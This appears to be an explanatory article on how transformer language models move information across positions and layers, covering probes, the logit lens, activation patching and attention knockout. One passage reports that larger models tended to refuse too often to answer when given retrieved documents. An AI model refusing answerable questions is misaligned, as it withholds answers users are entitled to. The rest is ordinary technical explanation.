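# Information bottlenecks in transformer models: how long-range dependencies are represented across layers

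## How a transformer moves information between positions and layers

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The right continuation often depends on something far back, such as a name that appeared once on the first page or a variable defined a thousand lines earlier. Researchers call such a link a long-range dependency. To predict correctly, the model has to move information from the distant text to the position where it makes its prediction, and the structure of the network determines which routes exist. An information bottleneck is a point on such a route that lets through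 less information than the prediction requires.

### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model uses a table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, which explains the architecture in program code, uses the sizes of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3: a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a stack of 96 layers. Newer models differ in size and in many details but share the same basic design.

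A transformer keeps one vector per position throughout its layers, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at one position the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The hidden state $h_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_t^0$ is the embedding. After the top layer, $L$, a final matrix turns $h_t^L$ into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the token at position $t+1$.

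Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP takes the vector at one position, computes a larger set of intermediate numbers from it (49,152 in GPT-3), and adds a combination of them back to the same vector. It does this separately at every position, with the same weights, so only attention moves information between positions. Any information from earlier text that affects a prediction has therefore passed through attention at least once.

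### Attention

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with the first three of them it makes three short vectors from the state at each position:

$$q_t = h_t^{\ell-1}W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j^{\ell-1}W_K, \qquad v_j = h_j^{\ell-1}W_V$$

The query $q_t$ stands for what position $t$ is looking for, the key $k_j$ for what position $j$ has to offer, and the value $v_j$ for the content that will travel if the two match. The head measures the match by the dot product of query and key and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

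$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. The weights are positive and sum to one. If position 3 has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 for positions 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so the weights are roughly 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream.

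The sums run only over positions up to $t$. Programmers impose this restriction, called the causal mask, by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

Following the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with small changes, the whole layer is

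$$m_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}}\Big(\sum_{j\le t} a_{t,j}\,v_j\Big)W_O, \qquad h_t^{\ell} = m_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(m_t^{\ell})$$

The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vectors before each part, and the signals that encode word order. Vaswani and colleagues encoded word order by adding sine and cosine waves to the embeddings. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

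An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves and in what form. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are completely separable. Each head can copy only a small part of a position's state, because its vectors are much smaller than the residual stream (128 dimensions against 12,288 in GPT-3). However, each GPT-3 layer has 96 heads, and each can copy a different part.

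### The reading rule

At layer $\ell$, position $t$ reads the layer $\ell-1$ states of positions up to and including $t$. It cannot read later positions because of the mask, and it cannot read states from layer $\ell$ or above at any position because keys and values come from the layer below.

The grid below applies the rule to a three-layer model and the text "Fido is a dog". It marks every state that can affect, or be affected by, the state at "a" after layer 2.

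| | Fido | is | a | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | – | – | affected by it | affected by it |
| Layer 2 | – | – | **this state** | – |
| Layer 1 | affects it | affects it | affects it | – |
| Layer 0 (embeddings) | affects it | affects it | affects it | – |

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) shows the same pattern for the general case, with influence reaching a block from directly below and from below to the left. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which layer $\ell$ at position $t$ can reach past states at positions $t'<t$ and layers $\ell'<\ell$. The lower layers at position $t$ itself bring the total to $t\times\ell$ states, here $3\times2$.

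Of the six states, layer 2 directly reads only the three in layer 1, and the embeddings affect it through those three. A path is a chain of attention reads and same-position steps that leads from one hidden state to another, and each step moves up one layer. This small grid has three paths from the embedding of "Fido" to the marked state. The content can stay at "Fido" through layer 1 and move to "a" in layer 2, move to "a" in layer 1 and stay there, or move to "is" in layer 1 and then to "a" in layer 2. On the third path, layer 1 can combine the content with "is" before it reaches "a".

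### "Fido is a dog" in memory blocks

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the rule as a restriction on a computer program. The program is a function f that runs once per token and receives only the token and its position, counted from 0. A perfect f would return "dog" for the input ("a", 2), but the input alone isn't enough to determine this, since almost any noun can follow "a". The function gets the missing information from a shared memory made up of numbered blocks, each with one cell per position.

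The function can access a block of memory only through a single instruction, which writes to the cell for the function's own position and then reads all cells up to and including that one. It must run this instruction exactly once per block, taking the blocks in order.

In the run on "a", f must write to memory_0 before it reads anything, so what it writes can depend only on "a" and the number 2. It then reads cells 0 to 2 of memory_0, which hold descriptions of "Fido", "is" and "a", each made without access to the other words. This is the run's first access to "Fido". The next stretch of code can combine the three descriptions, perhaps into "a noun for what Fido is", and f writes the result to memory_1. When f reads memory_1, it also gets the cell for "is", which can now reflect the phrase "Fido is". f repeats this procedure with further blocks, each holding the results of more computation,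 until it returns its answer.

In a transformer, memory_0 corresponds to the keys and values that layer 1 computes from the embeddings, memory_1 to those that layer 2 computes from the layer-1 states, and so on. In nostalgebraist's example, the function reaches memory_4 when it is 20% done and memory_16 when it is 80% done. The content of memory_16 can therefore draw on four times as much computation, but the computation at a later token that reads it has only 20% of the function left to use it. A result that takes many layers to compute can thus become available too late to be useful.

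### Why training requires the rule

When a model generates text, the restriction seems pointless. By the time the function starts on "is", the run on "Fido" has already filled every block, but the early code for "is" can read only memory_0.

Each position reads only what earlier positions wrote at the same depth, so that training, where the whole text is available from the start, can process all tokens in parallel. The computer can run the first stretch of f for all tokens at once, carry out all the writes to memory_0, then all the reads, and go on to the second stretch. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the most that GPT-3 accepts, 96 layers require 96 sequential stages. If the first layer could read the top-layer state of the preceding token, the run on each token would have to finish before the next could begin, and the text would require 196,608 stages. Generation also computes the same function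 as parallel training, so what the model learns in training holds during generation.

nostalgebraist credits this parallelism with most, perhaps even all, of the advantage of transformers over earlier designs. That may be too strong, since Vaswani and colleagues gave the short routes between distant words as a separate reason for using attention. But attempts to lift the rule show how much it saves. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, merged the states from all layers at each position into one memory vector that every layer at later positions could read. Their model then had to process training text token by token. In Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, the change is milder: a layer's keys and values come from its own output instead of the output of the layer below. Straightforward training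 again becomes sequential in position. The researchers reordered the attention computation to cut its memory traffic from the order of $N^2$ to $N\log N$ for $N$ tokens, but the MLP still had to handle one position at a time, and they trained on 512 sequences at once to keep the processor busy.

Wang and colleagues note that the rule brings no benefit during generation, because the model has to produce tokens one by one anyway. The rule still applies because the model was trained with it.

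### What the model keeps between tokens

During generation, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a KV cache, with one set per layer. When a new token arrives, the model computes a query, key and value for it at each layer, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The causal mask prevents earlier positions from reading later ones, so a new token cannot change earlier states, and the existing cache entries never need updating.

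The cache is large. By the formula in Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, one token takes up $2\times L\times n_{kv}\times d_{head}\times b$ bytes, where the 2 stands for key and value, $n_{kv}$ is the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_{head}$ the length of each vector and $b$ the bytes per number. For Google's Gemma 3 4B this gives 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB, for a token that may be three letters long. (In 29 of its 34 layers, Gemma attends only to a window of recent text, so tokens that have left the window need less.)

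A language model can reuse its internal work from earlier tokens, though people often mistakenly describe it as forgetting that work after each token and starting over from the printed text. When the model processes "dog" or a token ten thousand places later, it can still read the states it computed at "Fido". For example, layer 6 at every later position can read the output of layer 5 at "Fido". Wang and colleagues describe such computation as "not erased" but "depth-frozen", meaning that higher layers can read it but it can never return to the bottom of the stack. The one exception is the top layer's output, which has no layer above to read it, so it never enters the cache and affects later positions only through the token that the model picks.

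The correction does not depend on the cache, because the model's access to past states comes from its architecture. A program could discard the cache and run the entire text through the model again for each new token, and the model would recompute the same states and read them by the same rule. The cache avoids this repeated computation. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache in six models, always choosing the most probable token, and got identical text each time.

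### Distance in steps

Before transformers, the standard network for text was the recurrent network, which carries a single state along the sequence and updates it at each token. Content from position $i$ can reach position $j$ only through all $j-i$ updates in between. Oncescu and colleagues explain that each update should slightly shrink the signals passing through it to keep training stable, but a token's influence then fades quickly with distance. If every update kept 99% of a signal, a thousand updates would leave about 0.004% of it.

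Attention moves information from position 1 to position 1,000 in a single step, just as it does from position 999. Vaswani and colleagues compare layer types by the longest path between two positions in a text of length $n$. This path has a constant number of steps for attention, but grows in proportion to $n$ for recurrent layers. For convolutional layers, which combine each position with its neighbours, it grows at best as the logarithm of $n$. However, the computation for attention grows with $n^2$, because it compares every position with every earlier one.

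Information can still lose detail on this short path, because the value vector from position 1 arrives as one term in a weighted average. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging reduces resolution and used several heads per layer to counteract it. The short path also limits how many times content can be transformed in succession. A recurrent network transforms its state once per token, or a thousand times over a thousand tokens, whereas a transformer's content goes through at most $L$ layers in one pass, however long the text is.

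## What it means for information to be lost

Suppose a text begins "The meeting is on Tuesday", continues for a thousand tokens about other things, and ends "so we will all meet on". A researcher examines the hidden state at the last "on" and reports that the day is "there". That could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Four claims about presence

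The least demanding claim is that the state determines the day, meaning that texts naming different days never produce the same vector. Someone who knew the model's weights and had unlimited computing power could then work out the day from the vector. The claim can be true no matter how hard that would be.

A second claim is that a probe can decode the day. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. Its success depends on the kind of classifier used. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise with a measure of how much information a restricted family of predictors can extract from a signal. For example, an encrypted message may completely determine the original text but contain almost no usable information for a reader without the key.

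A probe's success doesn't show that a later component of the model can read the day. A probe learns its direction from the labels, whereas a head or an MLP has fixed weights and responds only to the directions those weights pick out. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a gap of this kind in Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from training. The hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model separated singular from plural subjects before the model's final matrix could express the difference. In a smaller Pythia model, the final matrix from training step 1,000, applied to hidden states from step 256, gave the correct next token about 4.5 times the probability that the step-256 matrix gave it (geometric mean).

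The last claim is that the model uses the day, meaning that its output changes if someone removes or replaces that information. Only an intervention can show this. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions it found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Further interventions suggested that attention does use the depth directions, so the experiment supports calling them unnecessary but not unused.

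A model can also use content that a probe misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the states at the same positions, but those states no longer affected the answer.

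Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Use and usability*, a review that spans neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is relevant to a goal, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Their example of an unusable format is the output of the retina, which carries an object's identity but needs much further processing before a linear decoder can extract that identity.

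### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If all seven days are equally likely, the uncertainty about the day, its entropy $H(Z)$, is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. The mutual information between the day $Z$ and a state $R$ is the amount by which seeing $R$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid R)$$

Suppose that $Z$ affects a third quantity $S$ only through $R$, which one writes as $Z \to R \to S$. The data processing inequality then holds:

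$$I(Z;S) \le I(Z;R)$$

Whatever a system computes from $R$ alone, it cannot gain information about $Z$ that $R$ lacks.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, apply this principle to three successive stages at the top of a transformer: the final state, the scores the model computes from it, and the answer with the highest score. From each stage to the next, uncertainty about the correct answer can only stay the same or grow. If the final state at the last "on" contains no information about Tuesday, the model can only guess.

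Lower in the stack it is easy to misapply the inequality. One might conclude that if the day is missing from a position after layer 5, it must also be missing there after layer 6. But layer 6 also reads the layer-5 states of all earlier positions, so the correct bound includes them:

$$I(Z;h_t^{\ell}) \le I(Z;\,h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_t^{\ell-1})$$

The embedding of the last "on" contains no information about the day. After an attention head copies information from "Tuesday" to that position, the position can hold all 2.8 bits. The information at one position can therefore rise and fall across layers, but the information in all positions taken together can never increase.

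The same point limits a theorem in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026). The theorem uses a stronger form of the inequality to explain why errors increase with distance: if content passes through $k$ noisy steps and each preserves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the information, at most $\alpha^k$ of it remains. This holds when each step receives only the output of the one before, as in a recurrent network. A transformer can read "Tuesday" directly from a thousand tokens away, so its architecture alone does not imply this decay.

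The inequality also does not limit how easy the information is to extract. Decrypting a message makes the text readable without adding information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a gain does not violate the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. A probe may therefore do better on layer 20 than on layer 10 even if layer 20 contains no new information.

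### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

The inequality leads to an exact definition of an architectural bottleneck. If every path from a source to a target crosses a set of states, the target can hold no more information about the source than those states hold jointly. The set is an architectural bottleneck if the network's structure, whatever its weights, limits it to less information than the target needs. A simple upper limit comes from counting, as in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016), since a variable with $|T|$ possible values can hold at most $\log_2 |T|$ bits.

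One example of a bottleneck is the token the model outputs at each step of generation. A top-layer state can affect later positions only through this token, which carries at most 15.6 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A middle-layer state at a single position usually doesn't limit information from distant text in this way, because the information can travel by other paths. If there is no path, no information can get through.

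Information theorists use the same word for something else. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code $\tilde X$ for a signal $X$ that preserves as much as possible about a target $Y$, as when one compresses speech sounds but keeps what identifies the words. In the notation of *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, the code should minimize

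$$I(\tilde X;X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X;Y)$$

The first term penalizes all the information the code keeps, and the second rewards information that helps predict $Y$. Increasing $\beta$ shifts the balance from compression toward prediction. Tishby's principle thus describes a good trade-off, in which irrelevant detail is discarded first. An architectural bottleneck, by contrast, is a physical limit and may block information needed to predict the target. Ordinary language-model training rewards correct prediction but has no term that penalizes keeping irrelevant content, so there is no general reason to expect a transformer to discard it.

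In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) limited the information that attention heads could send in a small vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of tokens. Murphy put a noisy channel behind each of the 36 heads and added a penalty to the training loss for the amount of information sent through the channels. Accuracy on a 100-class image set ranged from 69.2% for a model without attention to 78.2% for an unmodified one. About one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches was enough to raise accuracy by one to two points. Murphy needed the noise because "information" is hard to define usefully in a network that computes exact values. If such a network never maps two inputs to the same vector, the vectors have complete mutual information with the input, even when no component can distinguish them.

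### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Language models do have this property under idealized conditions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position, which makes the map from prompts to states injective. The theorem applies to transformers with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. It assumes:

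- exact real numbers and real-analytic components, meaning very smooth functions such as the exponential in the softmax;
- random initial weights from a continuous distribution;
- a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two prompts $s$ and $s'$, $\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. One example of weights that separate the prompts rules out the first case. When the prompts differ before the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues construct an example by making one head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into the probability-zero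 set, so training preserves the result. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

They also compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text from the model's states. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one produces a state that matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

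This recovery is weaker evidence about long-range dependencies than it seems, because SipIt needs the states at all positions and identifies each token from the state at that token's own position. It never has to find the first word of a text in the last state. Nikolaou and colleagues consider recovery from the last state alone possible in principle but have no efficient algorithm for it. Injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it, but that answer is hard to compute. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) also points out that the guarantee does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, and found that rounding the states to 4 bits left some prompts with identical states.

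Even where the theorem holds, it cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. With that extension, the probabilities of a model that confidently answers "Thursday" would still reveal, in their far decimal places, that the prompt contained "Tuesday". Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. That is right if "information" means what the state determines, but every component that needs the day could still be unable to read it.

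### A coin that the model did not forget

A model whose weights can preserve everything may still drop what it no longer needs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. A linear map could recover these beliefs from the residual stream.

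An informal follow-up experiment added a coin, a random token that affects the process for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The coin's outcome remained decodable long after it stopped mattering, although the experimenter had expected the model to discard it. Removing the coin's direction from the residual stream at that stage did not change prediction accuracy. The same removal while the coin still mattered sharply increased the loss, so the removal method worked, and the model had retained the old outcome without using it.

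Narrowing the residual stream did not make the model lose the coin's outcome either. The likely reason is that narrowing limits only how much each position can hold at one time. The coin token was still in the context, so attention could recover the outcome from it whenever a later position had not kept it. A simpler possible explanation is that one coin is only one bit, which even a narrow vector can easily hold. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but blocking attention to the coin token would help. The experimenter also proposed testing a type of network that cannot reread the text and has to carry its state forward. When the sequences contained many coins, the narrower models did lose some of the outcomes, starting with the oldest.

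The coin example also shows that good prediction does not require the compression in Tishby's principle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a related result for a larger open language model, OLMo-2-1B. The model performed poorly on the task, although a probe could decode the ideal belief from the model. Even replacing the entire residual state failed to steer its output.

### "Know but don't tell"

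Irrelevant content that stays unused does no harm. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), Lu, Gao and colleagues reported a more troubling case, in which a model seemed to have relevant content but did not use it. They tested models on two tasks. In one, the model received 100 pairs of random 128-bit keys and values and was asked for the value of one key. In the other, it received 30 documents and a question that one of them answered. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the state at the last token to predict which pair or document was relevant.

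On the key-value task, a probe on at least one layer could always locate the target information almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the information was absent. On the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model all showed this gap, which the researchers called "know but don't tell". The probes needed more layers to locate text in the middle of the input, and the model answered correctly less often when probe accuracy peaked at a later layer.

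The probes found the answer's location. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode this location without being able to produce the answer. The difference is large here because identifying one of 100 pairs takes 6.6 bits, while the value has 128. The last state could therefore identify the right pair without containing any of the value.

Karim and colleagues later probed Qwen2.5-3B for a word assigned earlier in the prompt. Each prompt assigned one word to a key and another word to a second key, with filler after each, then asked for the first word. When the model chose a wrong word after 256 filler tokens, a probe on its final-layer state still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. With 1,024 filler tokens, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the prompt restated the assignment near the question. Restating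 the assignment gives the model a new source close by, so the improvement doesn't show at what point the model failed to use the original one.

When a probe reads the correct answer from the final state but the model answers wrongly, the information may still be present in the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the state equal $Z$, and let the scores for answers 0 and 1 be $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z=1$. A probe of the state is correct on all of these errors, but the second score also determines $Z$, since it is $-2$ when $Z=0$ and $-1$ when $Z=1$. The information is lost only when the model picks the larger score.

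They therefore compared a decoder trained on the final state with one trained on the scores, using Pythia-1.4B and prompts with unfamiliar wording. They detected no advantage for the state on the fully trained model's 193 errors. But the decoders were right only 14% and 18% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the six answers in the prompt, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

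The gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model answers has practical uses, even though its cause is uncertain. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes on a single layer in each of 16 language models to classify retrieved documents as sufficient for an answer, insufficient or contradictory, with up to 91% accuracy. Smaller models tended to answer whether or not the documents were sufficient, while larger ones tended to refuse too often. Using the probe to decide when to answer reduced false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt.

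### Lost to a component

From here on, information counts as lost when it is no longer available to the components that need it. A component may be an attention head or MLP at a certain layer and position, or the final matrix that computes the output scores. Information is available to a component if some path can still deliver it in a form that the component's weights can pick out. If such a path exists but the model does not use it, the information is unused but not lost.

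Suppose a text mentions "Tuesday" and later ends in "on", where the model must predict the day. If the state at the last "on" doesn't contain the day in layer 5, the day isn't necessarily lost, because an attention head in layer 6 may still copy it from "Tuesday". If the day is still missing after the last attention layer, it is lost to that prediction, but the model can still read the states at "Tuesday" when it processes the next token.

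## How researchers trace the route of a piece of information

Suppose a text names a day, and a thousand tokens later a model correctly completes "so we will all meet on" with "Tuesday". Many paths connect the two positions, and the output does not show which ones carried the information. Researchers can read hidden states to see where the day can be decoded, change part of the computation to see whether the answer changes, or calculate a map of the whole route from one run.

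### Reading a hidden state

Researchers can train a separate probe for each layer and position to map where the day is decodable. Because a flexible probe can score well by memorizing, careful researchers also train it on a control task with random labels, where only memorization helps. Even a good score on the real labels doesn't show which route the day took. If the day becomes decodable at the last "on" in layer 12, some attention head has moved it there by then, but it could have come directly from "Tuesday" or from an intermediate position that already held a copy.

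The logit lens needs no training. It treats a state from the middle of the stack as if it were the final one and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $W_U$:

$$p_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(h_t^{\ell}W_U)$$

The researcher then looks at the most probable tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the lens to names. At the last token of "Iron Man", the layer-40 state of GPT-2 gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". This shows that the state already contains related content in directions that the output matrix can turn into words. Failing to find a word is only weak evidence that the content is absent, because lower layers may not use those directions and some useful content, such as "this is the third item in a list", has no token of its own. Geva and colleagues call the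 lens an approximation and trust it least in early layers. Other lenses, such as the Jacobian lens, are designed to correct for the difference between a middle layer and the top.

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to translate its internal states into text. The researcher takes a state from one run and pastes it into a second run on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; x →", replacing the state at "x". If the model continues with "Tuesday", its remaining layers could turn that state into the word. But those layers also do further computation, so the second run may produce information that the first never computed. The second prompt can also lead the model to an answer regardless of the pasted state, which researchers can check for by pasting in an unrelated state.

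None of these readings shows that the model used the content in the original run, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies probes and the logit lens as observational tools.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for causes by combining two runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, which names Tuesday, and store its hidden states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which is identical except that it names Thursday.
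3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one hidden state with the clean state from the same layer and position. The model computes everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves back toward "Tuesday".

The usual measure is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, describe. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, convert a margin $m$ of this kind into the share of the effect that the patch restores:

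$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If Tuesday leads Thursday by 4 points in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points lost to the corruption, or 75%.

Some of the results are certain in advance. Patching the embedding of the day fully restores the answer, because it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching the top-layer state at the last "on" does too, since the output depends on nothing else. The layers in between are the informative ones. If restoration falls at the day's position and rises at the last "on" between layers 15 and 18, information about the day moved from one position to the other in those layers. If patching a third position restores the answer for a few layers, the information probably passed through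 that position.

Researchers test whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer by putting its clean version into a corrupted run, and whether it is necessary by putting a corrupted or zeroed version into a clean run, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The results of both tests depend on the chosen pair of prompts. The Tuesday and Thursday prompts both call for a day of the week, so patching between them cannot find the components that determine that the answer should be a day.

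The result can depend on the choice of pair. In one well-known task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier study had looked for the responsible attention heads by comparing such prompts with ones in which the first year ended in "01". In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) found that all the heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for the "01" prompts. This makes sense because after "01" the model still has to avoid "00". When they used "00", the heads for comparing numbers became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because a person must choose the contrast. One can also read the result as a reason to test several contrasts. Khan and colleagues did this by selecting components with one way of corrupting the input and then testing them with others.

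The choice of measure also affects which components seem important. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a patch halves the score gap from 10 to 5. The probability of the right answer falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, so a researcher who reports probabilities may dismiss a component that one who reports scores would call important. Researchers also choose the replacement value. Draye and colleagues switched components off by setting them to zero and, separately, to their average, and reported whichever gave the smaller set of important components.

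Each patched state also requires its own run. Attribution patching reduces the cost by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure changes with each number in the state $z$:

$$\Delta m \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every component. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can miss a component when the softmax is saturated, because small changes then have no effect even though a full replacement would. Researchers therefore use it to find candidates and confirm them with exact patching. Another variant, back-patching, copies a state from a late layer into an earlier one to test whether the model computed a result too late to use it.

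### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a state for every component that reads it, so it can show that the state is on the route but not which component uses it next. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. This is possible because components add their outputs to the residual stream. To test whether a head in layer 5 affects the output through a head in layer 9, the researcher subtracts the layer-5 head's clean output from the layer-9 head's input and adds its corrupted output. Every other component still receives the layer-5 head's clean output. If the answer changes, the link between the two heads carries something the answer depends on.

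The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. There are also many links to test. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. In practice, researchers start from the output, find the components that affect it directly, and then look for the components that feed into those.

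### Attention knockout

Attention knockout removes a link instead of changing its content. To stop position $t$ from reading position $j$ in a given layer, the researcher sets the score to minus infinity in every head before the softmax:

$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; -\infty, \qquad \text{so that } a_{t,j}=0$$

Knockout extends the causal mask to one more pair of positions. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models, say it finds where critical information moves, while patching finds the states that hold that information.

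If blocking attention between two positions in certain layers makes the answer worse, the model depended on direct reads between those positions in those layers. If the answer doesn't change, the information may have crossed in an earlier layer or travelled through a relay position, a route the block leaves open. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and block attention in several neighbouring layers at once to reduce it.

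Cutting attention to one position also raises the weights on the others, because attention weights always sum to one. With weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, blocking the first position raises the other two to 0.27 and 0.73. The head then brings in three times as much content from those positions, which may cause some of the damage.

### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

The standard example of a knockout experiment is a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. They examined how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, the rest of the sentence expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. They tested each model only on sentences it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion).

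For each layer, the researchers blocked the last position from reading either the subject tokens or the other earlier tokens, which express the relation. The block covered a window of layers around that layer, nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. The last position thus receives information about the relation first and about the subject in later layers.

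To measure what the subject's state contains before the last position reads it, the researchers collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs related to each subject. They applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were among those words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. In GPT-2's embeddings, it was 19% for the best subject token. To find the source of the increase, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers, starting early in the stack. The share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they did the same to the attention outputs. The MLPs add facts from the model's weights to the state at the subject's own position before later positions read them, a process the researchers call subject enrichment.

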